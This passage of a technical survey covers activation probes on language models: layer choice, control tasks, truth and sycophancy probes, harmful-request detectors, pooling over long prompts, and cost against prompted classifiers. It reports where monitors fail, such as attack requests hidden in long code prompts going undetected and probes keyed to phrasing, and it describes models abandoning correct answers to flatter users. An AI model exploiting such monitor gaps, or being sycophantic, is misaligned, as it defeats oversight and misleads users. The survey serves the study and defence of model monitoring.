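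Most of these experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers replicated the findings in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models. Since GPT-2 and Pythia learned only to predict the next token, the results are good evidence that next-token training can produce a sentiment direction that the model uses. The results also fit Saunshi and colleagues' sentence-completion argument, because sentiment strongly affects which word follows "This movie is".

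### Why the middle layers often work better

Suppose an angry film review contains the words "I saw it last week in New York". At "New", the last layer only has to predict "York", so it can discard the information that the review is angry, just as the last layer in Shai and colleagues' transformers could discard information that no longer affected the next token. The middle layers need to keep that information because it could help predict later words, such as "and I left early".

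*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. Some middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. The best layer was often about halfway through the model. The comparison slightly favours the middle layers, because the best of many layers will beat any single layer partly by luck, but this is unlikely to explain the larger gains.

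They also measured how widely the states of a text's tokens spread out. If $p_i$ is the share of their total squared size that lies along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, the measure is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The prompt entropy of a text's token states is 0 when all the states lie along one line, and about 2.1 when they spread evenly over eight directions. In Pythia it falls sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues take the dip as a sign that next-token training makes the middle layers discard detail and keep more broadly useful information.

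Results from image models support the idea that training a model to predict the next step makes its last layers worse for classification. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, classifies best from its middle layers. Four other image transformers, including two trained to fill in hidden patches, classify better with every layer up to the last. But these models differ in more than their training task, and Dervishi and colleagues found signs of overspecialised last layers in text models trained to fill gaps. Next-token training is probably one of several causes of weak last layers.

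A layer can also give good results on familiar data and still be a bad choice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained to separate simple true statements from simple false ones were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

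The early probes may have detected only that words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, even when the sentence contains "not". Sentiment develops similarly across layers. Tigges and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, the first version of their paper, also reports that directions learned from the template reviews transferred best to real reviews in layers near the middle of the model. Someone choosing a layer should therefore test it on text that differs from the training data, including text with negations.

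### Does the probe read the label or learn the task?

A probe with enough weights and training examples can learn a task itself, using the hidden state only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition.

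A control task gives each word a fixed tag that no rule of grammar predicts, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag of each word. Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a different check, because it leaves nothing consistent to memorise. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested ELMo, which combines LSTM language models that read text in opposite directions, and an untrained LSTM that used ELMo's trained word vectors.

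| Probe | Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The random-tag control also helps explain why the untrained network trails ELMo's second layer by only 0.3 points. The untrained network's states make individual words easier to identify, so its probe probably relied more on memorised words, while ELMo's second layer seems to hold more information about grammar.

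*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. A probing method that the paper's other tests had favoured scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it look like the least selective method. Low selectivity can also be hard to interpret because a state that preserves each word's identity makes the random tags easy to memorise, even if the state contains the grammar too.

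Control tasks need adapting for whole texts, because if each text had its own random label, the probe couldn't learn anything that would help it label new texts. The random labels have to depend on something that several texts share. With film reviews, for example, every review of the same film could get the same random label, to test how easily the probe can identify the film.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly controls for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than this second control's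 by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't account for all of their success.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, set by what simpler inputs can already predict, and a ceiling, set by the best prediction from the full input. If the floor is 0.5, the ceiling 0.9 and the probe's score 0.6, the probe has recovered only a quarter of the available gain. Garg applied a floor based on the text alone to four well-known studies of language models, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

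### Truth in new subjects, formats and languages

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others. The same probes were barely better than guessing, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

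A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. So one direction can work for all of them, but training on one kind of statement doesn't reliably find it. This may help explain the results of *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which found that probes trained on one task often failed on others, and concluded that the model has no universal truth signal.

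That study also compared the probes' weights by ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues show that this can mislead, because hidden states barely vary along most directions and the weights there have little effect. They adjust for this with the covariance Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

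Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The high R² is less surprising given that the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Probe B was trained on that kind of text and is nearly perfect on it, so any probe whose scores agree with B's must also do well.

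Ying and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between models with and without further training. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Further training had apparently moved the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. A general truth direction can therefore be harder to find in the chat model, although an AUROC of 0.74 is not very good either.

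In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated the original true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but accuracy fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. Translation reduced accuracy more than its effect on the model's next-token predictions would suggest.

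Unlike most studies of transfer, this one trained new probes on the altered statements. The drop therefore can't come from applying a probe to the wrong kind of text, so truth must have become harder to read from the model's states. Some of the drop may come from the alterations, since machine translation can change a statement's meaning and heavy typos can hide the word that makes it false. Negation did almost no harm here, so the failure on negated statements in early layers was probably caused by the probe. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent in Gemma 3 4B, so larger models were not more robust.

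Truth probes also have trouble with statements that are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that across 16 models, most of the probes it compares often confidently label such statements as true or false.

### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate a set of harmful requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They then tested them on three unfamiliar sets. These are the accuracies for two of their models:

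| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

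The probes labelled most of the unfamiliar harmful requests from AdvBench as harmless, probably because those requests are instructions, like the harmless training examples from Alpaca, while the harmful training examples were mostly questions. A probe could then separate the training sets by their phrasing without detecting harm.

Further tests support this. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, so that test was too easy. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with AdvBench as the harmful set, recognised only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe recognised 96.0%.

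These results are better evidence about the training data than about what the model represents. Nothing in the training sets penalised the probe for relying on phrasing. The main experiments also used activations from the last token at the last layer, where classifiers often perform poorly. The table gives accuracy at one fixed threshold, so some of these probes may rank requests better than it suggests.

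Conversely, a probe can rank texts well but have a useless threshold. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well. But when the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, the unchanged threshold for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

Better training data can reduce both problems. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that resemble attacks in their training data, and their simplest probe wrongly flagged 11% of such questions in testing. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They removed training examples that could be classified from a few telltale words. Their best probe,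 trained only on synthetic conversations, had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data from other sources. They dropped ambiguous conversations from the test sets, which must have made the task easier.

### Pooling over long texts

Suppose a request for an attack takes up 100 tokens in a text of 900,000, and the probe gives those tokens a score of 5 and all the others −1. The mean score is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. The maximum is 5, which makes the attack easy to detect. But if an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high, using the maximum causes false alarms on about 59% of harmless texts of this length, compared with 0.1% of 1,000-token texts.

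Kramár and colleagues found both problems. They hid attack requests among code in very long prompts but chose the thresholds using short prompts. They also trained the probes only on shorter conversations, except where the table notes otherwise.

| Method | Missed attacks, short texts | Missed attacks, long texts | False alarms, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
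| Learned weighting (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum of ten-token weighted averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight most, but small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up. Training on long texts fixed this but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average worked almost as well without the extra training, presumably because averaging reduces the influence of any single odd token.

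Mean pooling can still be a good choice when the evidence is spread through the text. For example, whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, whereas a single sentence can make a long prompt an attack. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments on detecting high-stakes conversations, the mean and two kinds of weighted average worked best, and the last token consistently did badly. Taking the maximum came close only on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words there indicate the label.

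### Accuracy and cost against other classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B with language models prompted or fine-tuned to detect high-stakes conversations. The probes' average AUROC was similar to that of fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the probes used about a millionth of the computation. The largest prompted models ranked conversations better than the probes did. At thresholds that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Labelled examples from the intended setting helped the probe a lot. As few as 32 improved it, and with more it beat the prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

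The huge saving depends on the model already processing the text for another reason. Running a 70-billion-parameter model just to get its hidden states would save very little compared with prompting it for the label.

Kramár and colleagues averaged each method's errors, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, the probe they selected 2.64%, the smaller Flash-Lite 3.71% and the mean-pooled linear probe 6.18%. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models. The differences in error are uncertain, and newer language models would probably do better, but the probe should still cost far less because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

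A probe can also be combined with a prompted language model. The probe decides the cases it scores very high or very low, and the language model decides the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining the two helped, even when the language model was worse than the probe, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

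Fine-tuned classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar data too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a probe of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on datasets left out of the probe's training. At a strict threshold, the probe caught 64.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless texts. LlamaGuard, a language model trained to detect such requests, caught 97.4% with a 3.0% false-alarm rate, but it was 25.7 points worse than the probe at finding malicious instructions hidden in other material. Of two smaller text classifiers fine-tuned to detect malicious instructions, one caught none of the harmful requests, and the other caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.
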